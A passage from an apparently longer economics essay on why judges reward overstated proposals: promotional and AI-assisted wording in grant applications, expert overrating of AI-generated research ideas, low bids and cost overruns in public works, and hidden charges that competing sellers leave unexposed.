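This effect sounds huge because it compares the extremes. In *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024) report that promotional words made up a simple average of 1.02% of the text in funded Novo Nordisk biomedical proposals and 0.98% in unfunded ones, a difference of about one word in a 2,800-word proposal. On their estimates, an applicant who used 1.4% promotional words instead of the average 1% would have had roughly a 20% chance of funding instead of 17%.

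It's also unclear whether the words themselves made any difference. Applicants with new ideas have more reason to write "novel", and Peng and colleagues found some support for this. They scored each proposal's originality by whether it cited unusual combinations of earlier work, and more promotional proposals tended to score higher. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that promotional language reflects real innovation rather than mainly rhetoric.

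But the originality score didn't predict which proposals won funding. If promotional words worked by drawing reviewers' attention to original ideas, more original proposals should have been funded more often. This makes it harder to argue that the words helped only because they were true. However, the score may miss other kinds of merit, and applicants who had professional writing help may use more promotional words.

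The evidence on later success is weaker than it looks. Peng and colleagues found that more promotional proposals led to papers in journals with higher impact factors, which measure how often researchers cite a journal's articles on average. They didn't count citations of the papers themselves. *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* reports a link with those citations. But journal editors and researchers looking for papers to cite read abstracts, so the promotional wording could have impressed them too.

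To study how promotional words might influence funding, Peng and colleagues had a program replace them with neutral synonyms, such as "different" for "revolutionary". A language model then rated most of the proposals as less positive in tone. But no reviewers took part, and a proposal's tone no longer predicted funding once the researchers accounted for its share of promotional words. A better test would send plain and promotional versions of the same proposals to different reviewers. Qiu and colleagues call for experiments on the cause, but nobody seems to have run this test on a real panel.

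### Why nobody wants to write plainly

Suppose 100 researchers apply for 20 grants, and 20 of them have a new idea. At first, only those 20 call their idea "novel", so the panel can trust the word. Then 20 of the others start using it, and a "novel" proposal has a 50% chance of being new. Once all 100 use it, the chance is 20%, the same as for a proposal picked at random.

Until the last few give in, though, only ordinary proposals lack the word, so a researcher who describes a new idea plainly will look like someone who doesn't have one. Each applicant therefore has a reason to keep using the word even as it becomes less informative. As Vinkers told Retraction Watch, in a remark that The Scientist quoted, "If everything is ‘robust’ and ‘novel,’ then there is no distinction."

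Once everyone writes "novel", an applicant who wants to stand out needs a stronger word. The decline of "important" and the arrival of "groundbreaking" fit this pattern, which is similar to the possible race among chatbot developers over the length of answers.

Qiu and colleagues found that applicants who used fewer promotional words than average won grants less often than average, as we would expect from the race. The youngest applicants used about 50% more of these words than the oldest. Established researchers may need these words less because the panel already knows their work, or they may have learned to write proposals when plainer language was normal.

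### Proposals written with AI

Language models have made polished writing easy to produce. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much grant applicants use these models. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from 2021, before such tools were common, and compared its word choices with the originals to estimate what share of sentences in later abstracts a model had changed. They studied public NSF and NIH awards from 2021 to 2025 and confidential proposals, including unsuccessful ones, from two large American universities.

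AI use rose sharply from 2023. Many applicants used almost no AI, while another large group had models change roughly 10–15% of their text. Qian and colleagues compared proposals by the same researcher, so that differences in ability between researchers wouldn't distort the result. At NIH, going from fairly low to fairly high AI use was associated with a 4-percentage-point increase in the chance of funding. At NSF, they found no significant link.

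Proposals with more AI use also resembled the agency's recent awards more closely. The resemblance seems to go beyond style, because rewriting an old abstract with a model barely changed how distinctive it was. Applicants may propose more conventional ideas when they use AI, or they may save AI for their more conventional projects.

NIH projects with more AI use in their abstracts produced about 5% more papers in their first year or two, but there was no clear increase in highly cited papers. NIH may therefore have picked slightly more productive projects. But researchers who write proposals with AI probably write papers with it too, which could raise the number of papers without improving the research.

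AI use is also getting harder to measure. In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) counted words and phrases that language models overuse in 221,425 abstracts of funded projects. After ChatGPT's release, these terms became 52% more common at NSF, 27% at NIH and 54% at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public funder. In 2026 their frequency fell well below its peak at NSF and UKRI. Researchers may be using AI less, but newer models may write differently, or applicants may have learned which words to delete.

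Rules against AI writing are hard to enforce. In July 2025, NIH announced that it wouldn't treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicants' original work, and it limited each researcher to six applications a year. NSF encourages applicants to disclose their use of AI and holds them responsible for accuracy.

Funders are also receiving far more proposals. The European Research Council got 7,710 applications in its latest round of grants for early-career researchers, 60% more than a year earlier, and expects to fund 373 of them, according to Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026). Part of the increase came from a rule change that let people apply up to ten years after their doctorate instead of seven. But The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026) reports that applications for the council's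 grants to established researchers also rose by 37% between 2024 and 2026. The council's president, Maria Leptin, said language models help people write proposals much faster.

### Rating the same ideas before and after the work

The studies so far compare approval with rough measures of quality, such as the number of papers. Chenglei Si and colleagues came closer to measuring quality itself by having experts rate research ideas, then having other researchers carry out some of them.

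In the first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto paid 49 researchers to each write one idea for better ways to prompt language models. For each of seven topics, an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 4,000 ideas, only about 200 of them distinct, and ranked them. In one version of the test, reviewers received the AI's top-ranked ideas, and in another they received the AI ideas that a researcher had picked as the best. All the proposals followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them in the same style so that the wording wouldn't reveal who had written them.

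The 79 expert reviewers gave the AI's top-ranked ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. The overall scores were nearly equal, and they depended heavily on how exciting and novel an idea seemed and hardly at all on whether it seemed feasible. When the researchers split the reviewers in half, the two halves agreed on which ideas were among the best or worst only 56% of the time, barely better than guessing.

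For the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each an idea from the first study, without revealing whether a person or the AI had come up with it. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. They could change details, such as the dataset, but not the main method. Then 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, rated the results.

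| Average score out of 10 | 19 human ideas, before → after | Change | 24 AI ideas, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but this difference wasn't statistically significant when the researchers compared average scores per idea. So the study is good evidence that the experts had overrated the AI's ideas, but much weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

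Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. Afterwards they could see whether it had, and they noticed problems such as high computing costs and missing comparisons with simpler methods. Some AI proposals had also promised more than anyone could easily deliver. One reviewer liked an idea partly because native speakers of several languages would judge the results, but the researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money. Researchers made this kind of substitution in six AI ideas and no human ones. Leaving out those six didn't change the main result.

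Luck probably explains part of the drop. The 24 AI ideas in the follow-up had scored higher in the first study than its AI ideas did overall. Their expected effectiveness, for example, averaged 6.00 instead of about 5.5, and a second rating would tend to remove some of that excess. The optimizer's curse may also have contributed to the drop, because the AI's entries were the best of about 200 ideas per topic, while each person submitted only one. But the half-point excess is much smaller than the 1.88-point drop, and the AI's ranking agreed so poorly with the human reviewers that it probably didn't much favour the ideas they overrated.

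The follow-up covered only 43 small projects in one field, and the model dates from 2024, so newer ones may do better. The final scores are also still opinions, though of finished experiments. Even so, this is about the closest available test of whether approval matches quality in AI proposals. Nobody had trained the AI on these reviewers' choices, and the proposals all had the same style, so neither a learned incentive to please the reviewers nor promotional wording is likely to explain the result. Experts can apparently overrate an idea even when it is described in plain language.

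### What funders have tried

Many funders use structured forms that ask every applicant the same questions. A form can leave less room for decorative language. But Si and colleagues based their template on grant guidelines, including a question about what to do if the method failed, and reviewers still overrated the AI's ideas. A form can also favour applicants who can already answer its questions. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) compares a study of AI-driven news in a widely used language, which already has data and early results, with one in a small language, which has neither. If panels keep preferring the first kind of study, the smaller language will stay poorly studied.

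Other funders hide applicants' names or give their reputations less weight. Since 2025, for example, NIH reviewers have judged whether the researchers and their institution are adequate for the project instead of scoring them numerically. This should reduce the reward for calling a team "renowned". But a panel that knows less about the applicants has to rely more on what they wrote, so hiding names could make persuasive wording more valuable.

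Partial lotteries change the reward more directly. The Health Research Council of New Zealand, the Swiss National Science Foundation and the British Academy have all drawn lots among proposals that their reviewers judged good enough or couldn't rank against each other. If 40 proposals pass review and 20 win the draw, an applicant who would pass anyway gains nothing from extra polish. But someone close to the cut-off still gains a lot, and few applicants can be sure which side of it they are on.

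No study seems to have measured how any of these changes affects promotional wording. The nearest evidence is a randomised trial, cited by Millar and colleagues, in which journal editors tried to reduce spin, or misleading presentation of results, in the conclusions of abstracts. The trial found no significant effect.

Some funders have started using AI to handle large numbers of applications. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) describes a cybersecurity competition in which AI rejected half the proposals before any person read them. After a backlash, the funder, CRANE, agreed to reassess all the rejected proposals, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

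AI reviewers may not be much worse than individual human reviewers at the first stage. In a test on 2,267 British applications, *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) found an average correlation of only 0.24 between two human reviewers' scores, and 0.19 between a human's scores and those of the best model, Gemma 3 27B. But anyone can download that model, so if a funder used it to screen proposals, applicants could run many drafts through it and submit the one that scored highest.

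## Low bids and cost estimates in public contracts

A cost estimate is easier to check than a word like "groundbreaking", because people can eventually compare it with the project's actual cost. But by then it's too late to choose differently, and the low estimate may be the reason the project went ahead.

Large public projects usually involve two competitions. First, a promoter, such as a city that wants a railway, estimates the cost and competes for government money. If the government approves the project, contractors bid to build it, and the agency in charge often has to take the lowest acceptable bid. Both the promoter and the contractors can gain from giving a low figure, and both may know more about the likely cost than the government or agency choosing among them.

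### The record of cost overruns

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared estimated and actual construction costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries, completed between 1927 and 1998 at a total cost of about $90 billion. The estimates were the ones decision makers had when they approved each project, and the costs were adjusted for inflation. Actual costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects, and the average overrun across the whole sample was 28%.

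| Type of project | Number | Average overrun | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 45% | 38 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% | 62 |
| Roads | 167 | 20% | 30 |

The sample includes only projects with usable records, so it isn't random. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think this makes the averages too low, since agencies with embarrassing overruns have less reason to share their data. Overruns also vary widely by type of project. In their 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done*, Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner give average overruns of 1% for solar power, 39% for rail and 120% for nuclear power.

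### Lying, optimism and selection

Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that promoters mostly lie to get their projects approved. They argued that honest estimates would err in both directions and improve as forecasters learned, but the estimates in their sample were mostly too low and did not improve over 70 years. Promoters also have a motive, because American cities compete for a limited pool of federal transit grants, and a city with an honest estimate may lose the money to one with a flattering estimate. States get most of their federal highway money by formula rather than by competing for it, which the researchers suggest may be why road estimates were more accurate.

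Promoters may instead believe their own estimates. People tend to expect a project to go better than similar projects have gone, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56, though they weren't competing for anything.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues doubt that a whole profession could stay sincerely optimistic for 70 years. This objection seems weaker than they suggest. A railway forecaster may wait ten years to learn the final cost, and the advisers in Van Zant's experiments kept exaggerating even when they learned the result after every prediction. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also knew the decision year for only 111 projects, so they could have missed a modest improvement in the estimates.

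The optimizer's curse, applied to costs instead of benefits, can also cause overruns when bidders are neither dishonest nor optimistic. Suppose five builders estimate the cost of a clinic that will really cost 100. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard error of 10, and each builder bids its estimate. The lowest of five draws from a bell curve averages 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so the winning bid averages about 88. If the client pays the true cost, the overrun is about 13%. The winning bid is too low 97% of the time, because it can be too high only if all five builders overestimate.

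Builders who understand the problem can each add 12 to their estimates, which brings the average winning bid back to 100. But a builder who doesn't make this correction will win more often than the ones who do.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that the same thing happens when a government picks projects from a list. They took 461 road and rail projects that had competed for places in Sweden's transport plan for 2010–2021 and treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones. They then added unbiased random errors and selected the 100 projects with the highest estimated ratio of benefits to costs. The selected projects cost about 15% more than estimated when the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, and about 30% more when it was 50%. Stricter selection increased the overrun, which reached almost 40% when they selected one project in ten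 with errors of 40%.

Those figures are in the same range as real ones. The 21 earlier studies that Eliasson and Fosgerau cite found average overruns of between 0% and 50%. Selection is also an answer to both of Flyvbjerg's statistical arguments, because it produces errors mostly on one side and will keep producing them for 70 years if the estimates stay equally noisy. It can apply even to projects that seem too unusual to have had competitors, since Eliasson and Fosgerau point out that officials usually drop many ideas, partly because of rough cost estimates, before the public hears of any.

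They say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, because promoters may also lie. Their result also depends on the size of honest errors, which they assumed rather than measured.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Looking at the losing bids can help determine whether selection alone explains a low winning bid. In the example with five honest builders, the four losing bids average about 103, and all five average 100. If all five averaged 85 for a job that costs 100, selection couldn't be the whole explanation, because something would have lowered the losing bids too. Real bids are harder to interpret, since they include profit and some builders can do the job more cheaply. This test is usually impossible for promoters' estimates, because nobody builds the rejected railways and their actual costs remain unknown.

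Counting rivals helps less. Selection predicts larger overruns when more builders compete, but more competition could also tempt builders to lie.

Losing bids don't show whether bidders lied or were too optimistic, since both would make every bid too low. Telling the two apart takes evidence of what people privately believed, such as an internal estimate higher than the published one. The planning scholar Martin Wachs gathered some of this evidence in the 1980s by interviewing people who had worked on American transit projects. Planners, engineers and economists repeatedly told him that they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's costs and raised its passenger numbers for a local politician who wanted it built. Other forecasters said they kept estimates low to save public money, because they believed contractors spend whatever the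 budget allows. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that a false estimate can waste far more by getting the wrong project built.

Project documents often don't show whether a low estimate was sincere. When the company behind the Channel Tunnel sold shares in 1987, its prospectus described 10% as a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs. The tunnel ended up costing about twice the forecast, but the prospectus doesn't show whether the directors believed its figures.

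Wachs's interviews are good evidence that some forecasters lied, but the interviews covered only a few projects, and Wachs called most of the evidence circumstantial. Nobody seems to have worked out how much of the average overrun comes from lying. I expect the share to differ a lot between a railway competing for a grant and a routine road repair.

### How a low bid can pay

Unlike the AI bidders described earlier, a builder who wins a contract has to carry it out. If the work costs 100, a builder who wins at 88 and must deliver at that price loses 12. Bidding too low on purpose makes sense only if the builder can get more money later or walk away.

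Contractors can get more money through the prices they bid for individual items. American highway agencies often list the quantities of material they expect a job to need, and each contractor bids a price per unit. The lowest total for those quantities wins, but the agency pays for the quantities the job actually uses. A 2007 draft of *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, by Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, gives an example in which the agency expects a job to need 25,000 tons of asphalt and 10,000 square yards of sidewalk. A contractor studies the plans and concludes that the job will take 30,000 tons of asphalt and only 7,000 square yards of sidewalk.

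| | Ordinary prices | Skewed prices |
|---|---|---|
| Asphalt, per ton | $25.00 | $26.60 |
| Sidewalk, per square yard | $9.00 | $5.00 |
| Rumble strips, each | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Total bid, on the agency's quantities | $715,250 | $715,250 |
| Payment, on the real quantities | $813,250 | $833,250 |

The two bids have the same total, but the contractor would receive $20,000 more with the skewed one. It could also skew its prices to win the contract. If it bid $5 for sidewalk and about $25.93 for asphalt, it would still receive $813,250, but its bid would be almost $17,000 lower. A rival that could build the road for less might then lose to a contractor that was better at spotting the agency's mistakes.

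In a draft study of 414 California paving contracts from 1999 and 2000, the state paid an average of about $155,000 more than the winning bid. Contractors charged only slightly more for items that exceeded the planned quantity. When a job used 10% more of an item than planned, they had priced it about a quarter of 1% higher. The state can reject a bid with strange unit prices and can reopen an item's price if its quantity changes by more than 25%.

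Changes were also expensive because they interrupted the work and started arguments about who should pay. The researchers call these expenses adaptation costs. In the version they published in 2014, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis estimate them at 7.5–14% of the winning bid, much more than the contractors' markups. In the earlier draft, contractors who could expect more extra work bid higher. If payments for changes were pure profit, those contractors would have bid about a dollar less for each extra dollar they expected, to win the job. The higher bids may partly reflect difficult roads, which both cost more and need more changes, though the researchers tried to correct for this. On their account, taxpayers pay for poor plans through higher bids, and contractors don't get rich from the changes.

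Vermont's contractors seem to have gained more from strategic pricing than those Bajari and colleagues studied. In *Strategic Bidding and Contract Renegotiation*, Jung, Kosmopoulou and colleagues (2016) examined 312 state construction projects from 2004 to 2009, 82% of which were formally changed after the award. They estimate that strategic pricing raised profit margins by 3–4% on a typical project and by 7–9% on the items whose quantities changed. Contractors kept their total bids competitive by charging less for items unlikely to change. Unlike Bajari and colleagues, Jung and colleagues found no sign that changes raised costs disproportionately. The studies used different methods and covered different states, so it's hard to say whether Vermont's contractors were better at strategic bidding.

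Frequent contract changes don't prove that bidders planned them. *Contractual Rigidity and Political Contestability* found that public bodies renegotiate contracts more often than private companies with comparable contracts, especially where elections are competitive. It argues that a private client can quietly accept a small departure from the contract, while officials who face political opponents need to put it in writing.

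### When Turin started taking the lowest bid

A builder can also profit from a low bid if it is willing to abandon the job. Suppose a job will cost either 90 or 110, with equal probability, and a firm bids 95. If it has to finish, it gains 5 or loses 15, for an average loss of 5. But a firm with few assets might lose only 2 by abandoning the job. It then gains 5 or loses 2, for an average gain of 1.5, and it can demand a higher price by threatening to leave. Choosing the lowest bid therefore tends to favour firms that would lose little by abandoning the job.

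Italy used to guard against this with average-bid auctions, which automatically threw out the biggest discounts and gave the contract to a firm near the middle. Firms responded by trying to guess one another's bids, and some formed cartels to move the average. In 2003, after about 95 firms were accused of forming eight cartels, the city of Turin began choosing the lowest credible bid instead. The surrounding county did the same two months later. In *Awarding Price, Contract Performance, and Bids Screening*, Decarolis (2014) compared the city and county with similar authorities that kept average-bid auctions. The table gives estimates from the paper's 2013 draft. The reserve price is the most the authority will pay.

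| Effect of the switch | City of Turin | County of Turin |
|---|---|---|
| Winning discount | up 13% of the reserve price | up 8% of the reserve price |
| Cost overrun | up 6% of the reserve price | about a third of the city's increase, not statistically significant |
| Delay in finishing | up 28% of the planned time | about a third of the city's increase, not statistically significant |
| Time taken to award the contract | 24–34 days longer | 35–59 days longer |

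On these figures, overruns cancelled nearly half of the city's savings, or at least half according to the published abstract. The city still seems to have paid less per job than before, although it waited longer for the work. Part of the saving probably came from breaking up the cartels.

The county took longer to award contracts, apparently because its engineers checked low bids more carefully, and it had smaller overruns. This suggests that checking bids reduces overruns, but the county also differed in other ways. It depended on state money, so it had less room to pay contractors extra, and road maintenance was one of its main jobs. Only two authorities switched, so the study can't separate these explanations.

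Going back to average-bid auctions would be an expensive way to avoid overruns. Decarolis (2018), in *Comparing public procurement auctions*, estimated that they would cause an efficiency loss of at least 11–41%, largely because the firm that can do the work most cheaply often doesn't win the contract.

### Checking the numbers before choosing

An independent estimate gives the judge something to compare with the proposer's figure. California's engineers publish an estimate for each road contract, and these estimates predicted the bids very closely. They also help the engineers notice a suspicious price for a single item, such as sidewalk. But contractors profit from skewed prices by finding errors in the agency's quantities, so a careless estimate can enable the skewed pricing it should prevent.

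Reference class forecasting starts from the record of similar finished projects instead of the details of the plan. British guidance from 2004, which Flyvbjerg helped write, recommended adding 40% to rail estimates for an even chance of staying within budget, or 57% for an 80% chance. Eliasson and Fosgerau point out that adding the same percentage to every project makes the total budget more realistic but leaves the ranking unchanged. Using different percentages for different types of project can change the ranking. A railway estimated at 100 looks cheaper than a road estimated at 115, but adding the average overruns from 2002 brings the railway to 145 and the road to 138.

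Adding a percentage to promoters' cost estimates works best if promoters don't adapt to it. A promoter who knows that the government will add 40% can submit a lower estimate to compensate, and an honest promoter will then look too expensive. In Eliasson and Fosgerau's model, demanding a higher ratio of benefits to costs instead selects better projects on average, but it widens the gap between estimates and results.

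Article 69 of Directive 2014/24/EU requires a public authority to ask bidders to explain bids that look abnormally low. The explanation might be a cheaper building method. The authority can reject the bid if the evidence doesn't account for the price, and must reject it if the price is low because the bidder breaks environmental, social or labour law. The directive doesn't define "abnormally low", which leaves much of that judgment to the authority's engineers. Turin's experience is probably the best guide to the effect of such checks. According to Decarolis's abstract, screening prevented performance from getting worse, but it cut the initial savings by a third and delayed the awards.

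The directive also limits how much a winning bidder can gain after the award. Beuve and Saussier (2021), in *Renegotiations of public contracts*, note that it and a companion directive were the first European procurement rules to cover changes during a contract. For example, the directive generally caps the price increase from an unforeseen change at 50% of the original contract value, which is still more than enough for a builder who bids 12% too low to recover the shortfall.

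### Making the winner pay for a bad bid

A performance bond is a guarantee, usually from an insurer or bank, that pays the client if the contractor fails to finish. If the firm that bid 95 had to repay a bond of 20 after walking away, finishing would cost it less even in the bad case, so it would have no reason to bid that low. The insurer also risks its own money, so it has a reason to check the firm before the client signs the contract. US law requires bonds for the full value of most large federal construction contracts, while the Italian guarantees in Decarolis's data usually covered about 20% of the reserve price. The overruns in Turin might therefore have been smaller under American rules. A bond does little to prevent skewed prices, though, because a contractor using them intends to finish the job.

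When buyers score bidders on past performance, a contractor that finishes a job but does it badly hurts its chances of winning later contracts. Francesco Decarolis, Giancarlo Spagnolo and Riccardo Pacini studied an Italian utility that announced it would use such scores in future auctions. Its suppliers' performance improved substantially, much of it soon after the announcement, without a clear rise in prices. The suppliers had good reason to care about their scores because the utility inspected their work regularly and had more contracts to offer, whereas a builder that expects to work for a client only once has less reason to care.

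Britain's Procurement Act 2023, most of which took effect in February 2025, generally requires public bodies to set at least three performance measures for contracts worth more than £5 million and to publish assessments against them. It also lets them exclude suppliers for serious failures on earlier contracts. Before rejecting a bid because its price is abnormally low, a public body must give the bidder a chance to show that it can do the work. As of late 2026, many of the large construction jobs awarded under the Act are unfinished, so it's too early to know whether the Act has made bids more honest.

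## Hidden charges that competing sellers do not expose

Contractors who skew their prices profit from mistakes in a highway agency's quantity estimates. A rival that spots the same mistake could warn the agency, or it could say nothing and skew its own prices. Shoppers similarly depend on rival sellers to expose charges that a seller leaves out of its advertised price.

Economists use the term "shrouded attribute" for a cost or drawback that buyers tend to overlook and sellers choose not to mention. Printer ink is a well-known example. Gabaix and Laibson, in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), report that the cartridges used over an inkjet printer's life cost ten times as much as the printer. In one study, only 3% of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine. In a British survey, about half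 of bank customers knew nothing about what their bank charged for common services.

Rival sellers know about these charges and could presumably win customers by exposing them. Theory gives good reasons to expect buyers to learn about the charges even without rivals.

### Why silence should look bad

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't lie about them, perhaps because a demonstration would expose the lie. Sanford Grossman published a similar argument the same year.

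Suppose products have a quality from 1 to 5, all equally common. A buyer who hears nothing about a product might guess that it's a 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 then do better to reveal their quality, which leaves only products of quality 1 to 3 among the silent sellers. Their average is 2, so a seller with a 3 should reveal it too. The average then falls to 1.5, so a seller with a 2 should do the same. In the end only the worst sellers stay silent, and the buyer can safely assume that a silent seller's product is a 1. This process is called unravelling.

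This argument depends entirely on the buyer's suspicion, and a buyer becomes suspicious only after noticing that something is missing. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can detect any withholding, but a hotel guest who has never thought about parking charges won't notice that an advertisement leaves them out.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition generally can't make up for a judge's lack of sophistication or information, but it can if the rivals' interests are sufficiently opposed. In a lawsuit over a debt, for example, any fact that hurts one side helps the other, so one side will usually want to mention it. Two hotels compete for the same guest, but if both charge for parking, neither wants her to think about it.

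### What people reveal in the laboratory

In *Disclosure of information under competition*, Sheth (2019) tested unravelling with 173 people, mostly students, at the University of Nottingham. Participants acting as sellers each drew a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it. Those acting as buyers saw either the number or a blank, then guessed the number. Buyers earned more for accurate guesses, and sellers earned more when buyers guessed high. In the competitive version, each buyer faced two sellers and named a favourite, who then had a 75% chance of being the one paid.

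| Number drawn | Revealed with one seller | Revealed with two sellers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| 2 | 24.6% | 41.3% |
| 3 | 71.4% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 91.1% | 97.7% |
| 5 | 97.1% | 98.2% |

Competition led sellers to disclose middling numbers more often, but it had no significant effect on how often they disclosed 1s. It also didn't make buyers significantly more suspicious when a seller left the number blank. Buyers earned more because they saw fewer blanks.

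Participants got no feedback between rounds, so they had little chance to learn. Sheth describes a 1989 auction experiment by Forsythe and colleagues in which buyers did come to assume the worst over time. In another, however, by Penczynski and Zhang (2017), competition increased disclosure, but buyers still didn't allow for what sellers had left out.

Sheth's sellers could reveal only their own numbers. Exposing a charge that competitors also hide is a different decision, because it changes what buyers think of every seller.

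### The honest hotel

Gabaix and Laibson give an example of a seller that tries this. A hotel room costs $100 to supply. The typical guest also spends $20 on extras such as parking and room service, which she doesn't think about when she books. For simplicity, the extras cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes the advertised price down to $80, since the extras cover the other $20 of the hotel's costs.

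An honest rival offers free extras, warns guests about the other hotel's charges and asks $100 for a room, because it has no other income. A guest who hears the warning could pay the $100, or she could take the other hotel's $80 room and avoid the extras, for instance by taking taxis instead of renting a car that she would have to park. If she would pay $10 to avoid that inconvenience, the $80 room effectively costs her $90, so she chooses it.

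The warning has helped the guest and cost the first hotel $20, but the honest hotel still has no customer. Charging openly for extras wouldn't help it either, because a $90 room with $10 of extras also comes to $100. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. Once buyers understand a hidden charge, they become less profitable to every seller, so no seller wants to teach them.

In this example, every guest starts out unaware of the extras. If only a share α of guests are unaware, only they pay for extras, and the competitive room price is $(100 − 20α). An aware guest then pays $(110 − 20α), counting the inconvenience of avoiding the extras. This is less than the honest hotel's $100 only if α is above one half. More generally, hotels can all stay silent if the unaware share is larger than the cost of avoiding the extras divided by the highest price a hotel can charge for them. Here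 that ratio is 10/20.

The most important assumption is that enough guests are unaware of the extras. If everyone thought about them, guests would expect the worst of any hotel that didn't list its prices, and unravelling would lead hotels to disclose them. Guests must also be able to avoid the extras fairly cheaply, and the hotel must be unable to turn away those who do. The result holds even when hotels can disclose the charges for free, as in Gabaix and Laibson's model. It doesn't require collusion or high profits either, since competing hotels return the $20 to guests through lower room prices.

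Warning only some guests can make the others worse off. If 10% of guests learn to avoid the extras, the room price rises to $82, and an unaware guest pays $102 instead of $100. Guests also learn from their own bills, and Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay less in add-on fees the longer they have had an account. But new customers keep arriving, people forget small charges, and sellers invent new ones.

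### Products that informed buyers wouldn't want

*Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) studies hidden charges that everyone who buys the product has to pay. It assumes that the advertised price can't fall below a floor, so competition can't return all the hidden profit to buyers. A mutual fund, for example, can't pay new investors to join, because US law stops it from favouring them at the expense of existing ones.

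In their model, a firm stays silent if:

s(f + a − c) ≥ v − c

Here s is the firm's share of buyers, f is the lowest price it can advertise, a is the hidden charge, c is the cost of supplying the product, and v is the most an informed buyer would pay. The left side is what the firm earns per buyer in the market by staying silent. The right side is the most it could earn by exposing the charges and winning every buyer at a total price of v.

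Suppose a home-repair plan costs $60 to supply and has an advertised price of $50 and a hidden charge of $40, so each sale earns $30. Buyers would pay up to $70 if they understood the charges. A firm that exposed the charges could sell to everyone at $70 and make $10 per buyer. If two firms split the market equally, each averages $15 per buyer in the whole market, so neither gains by exposing the charges. If four firms split it, each averages only $7.50, so a firm would make more by exposing them.

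If the plan is worth only $55 to buyers, it costs more to supply than an informed buyer would pay. Exposing the charges would then destroy the market for every firm, including the one that exposed them, so all the firms stay silent, however many there are. Heidhues and colleagues conclude that if many firms enter a market and its charges stay hidden, the product is probably wasteful.

This conclusion depends on the price floor. Without one, competition can return the hidden charge to buyers through a lower advertised price, and sellers can continue to keep quiet about the charge even if the product is valuable and many firms sell it.

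Sellers may also stay quiet about hidden charges when a better product exists. If investors understood the fees on actively managed funds, many would switch to index funds, which track the market. But competition leaves little profit in index funds, so even a company that mostly sells them may gain little from educating investors. It has a stronger motive if it can run index funds more cheaply than its rivals and that advantage is worth more than its share of the profits from hidden fees.

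### When a better seller has a reason to speak

*Excessive Competition for Headline Prices* (Inderst and Obradovits, 2016) also finds that a better seller can gain by exposing hidden charges. In its model, some buyers see two offers and choose the one with more quality per dollar of advertised price, while others see only one.

Suppose a good hotel room is worth $150 to a guest and costs $100 to supply, while a basic room is worth $100 and costs $70. If both hotels charge what the rooms cost, the good room offers $1.50 of value per dollar and the basic room $1.43. If each hotel then hides a $30 charge and cuts its advertised price by $30, the advertised prices fall to $70 and $40. The good room now appears to offer $2.14 of value per dollar and the basic room $2.50, so guests who compare these ratios prefer the basic room. The good hotel could win them back by exposing the charges.

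The hotel would also lose its own hidden charge, including the money it collects from guests who never compare. In the full model with these costs and values, exposing a $30 charge is profitable only if at least 75% of guests compare offers. If consumer protection law limited hidden charges to $15, 60% would be enough. A partial limit can therefore restore the motive to reveal, but only for a hotel with a better offer than its competitor's, because two hotels of equal quality would both lose the charge without either gaining an advantage.

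The threat of exposure can change what sellers offer even if nobody carries it out. If hotels choose their quality first, a hotel that expects a rival to expose its charges may decide not to offer basic rooms. Both hotels then offer good rooms and keep their hidden charges. So competition can have an effect even when nobody exposes a competitor, though buyers may still not know the full price.

### Late fees on StubHub

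StubHub, a ticket resale website, tried something close to the honest hotel's strategy. In January 2014 it began showing visitors the full price from the start, including its fee of about 15%, while Ticketmaster and other sites added their fees at checkout.

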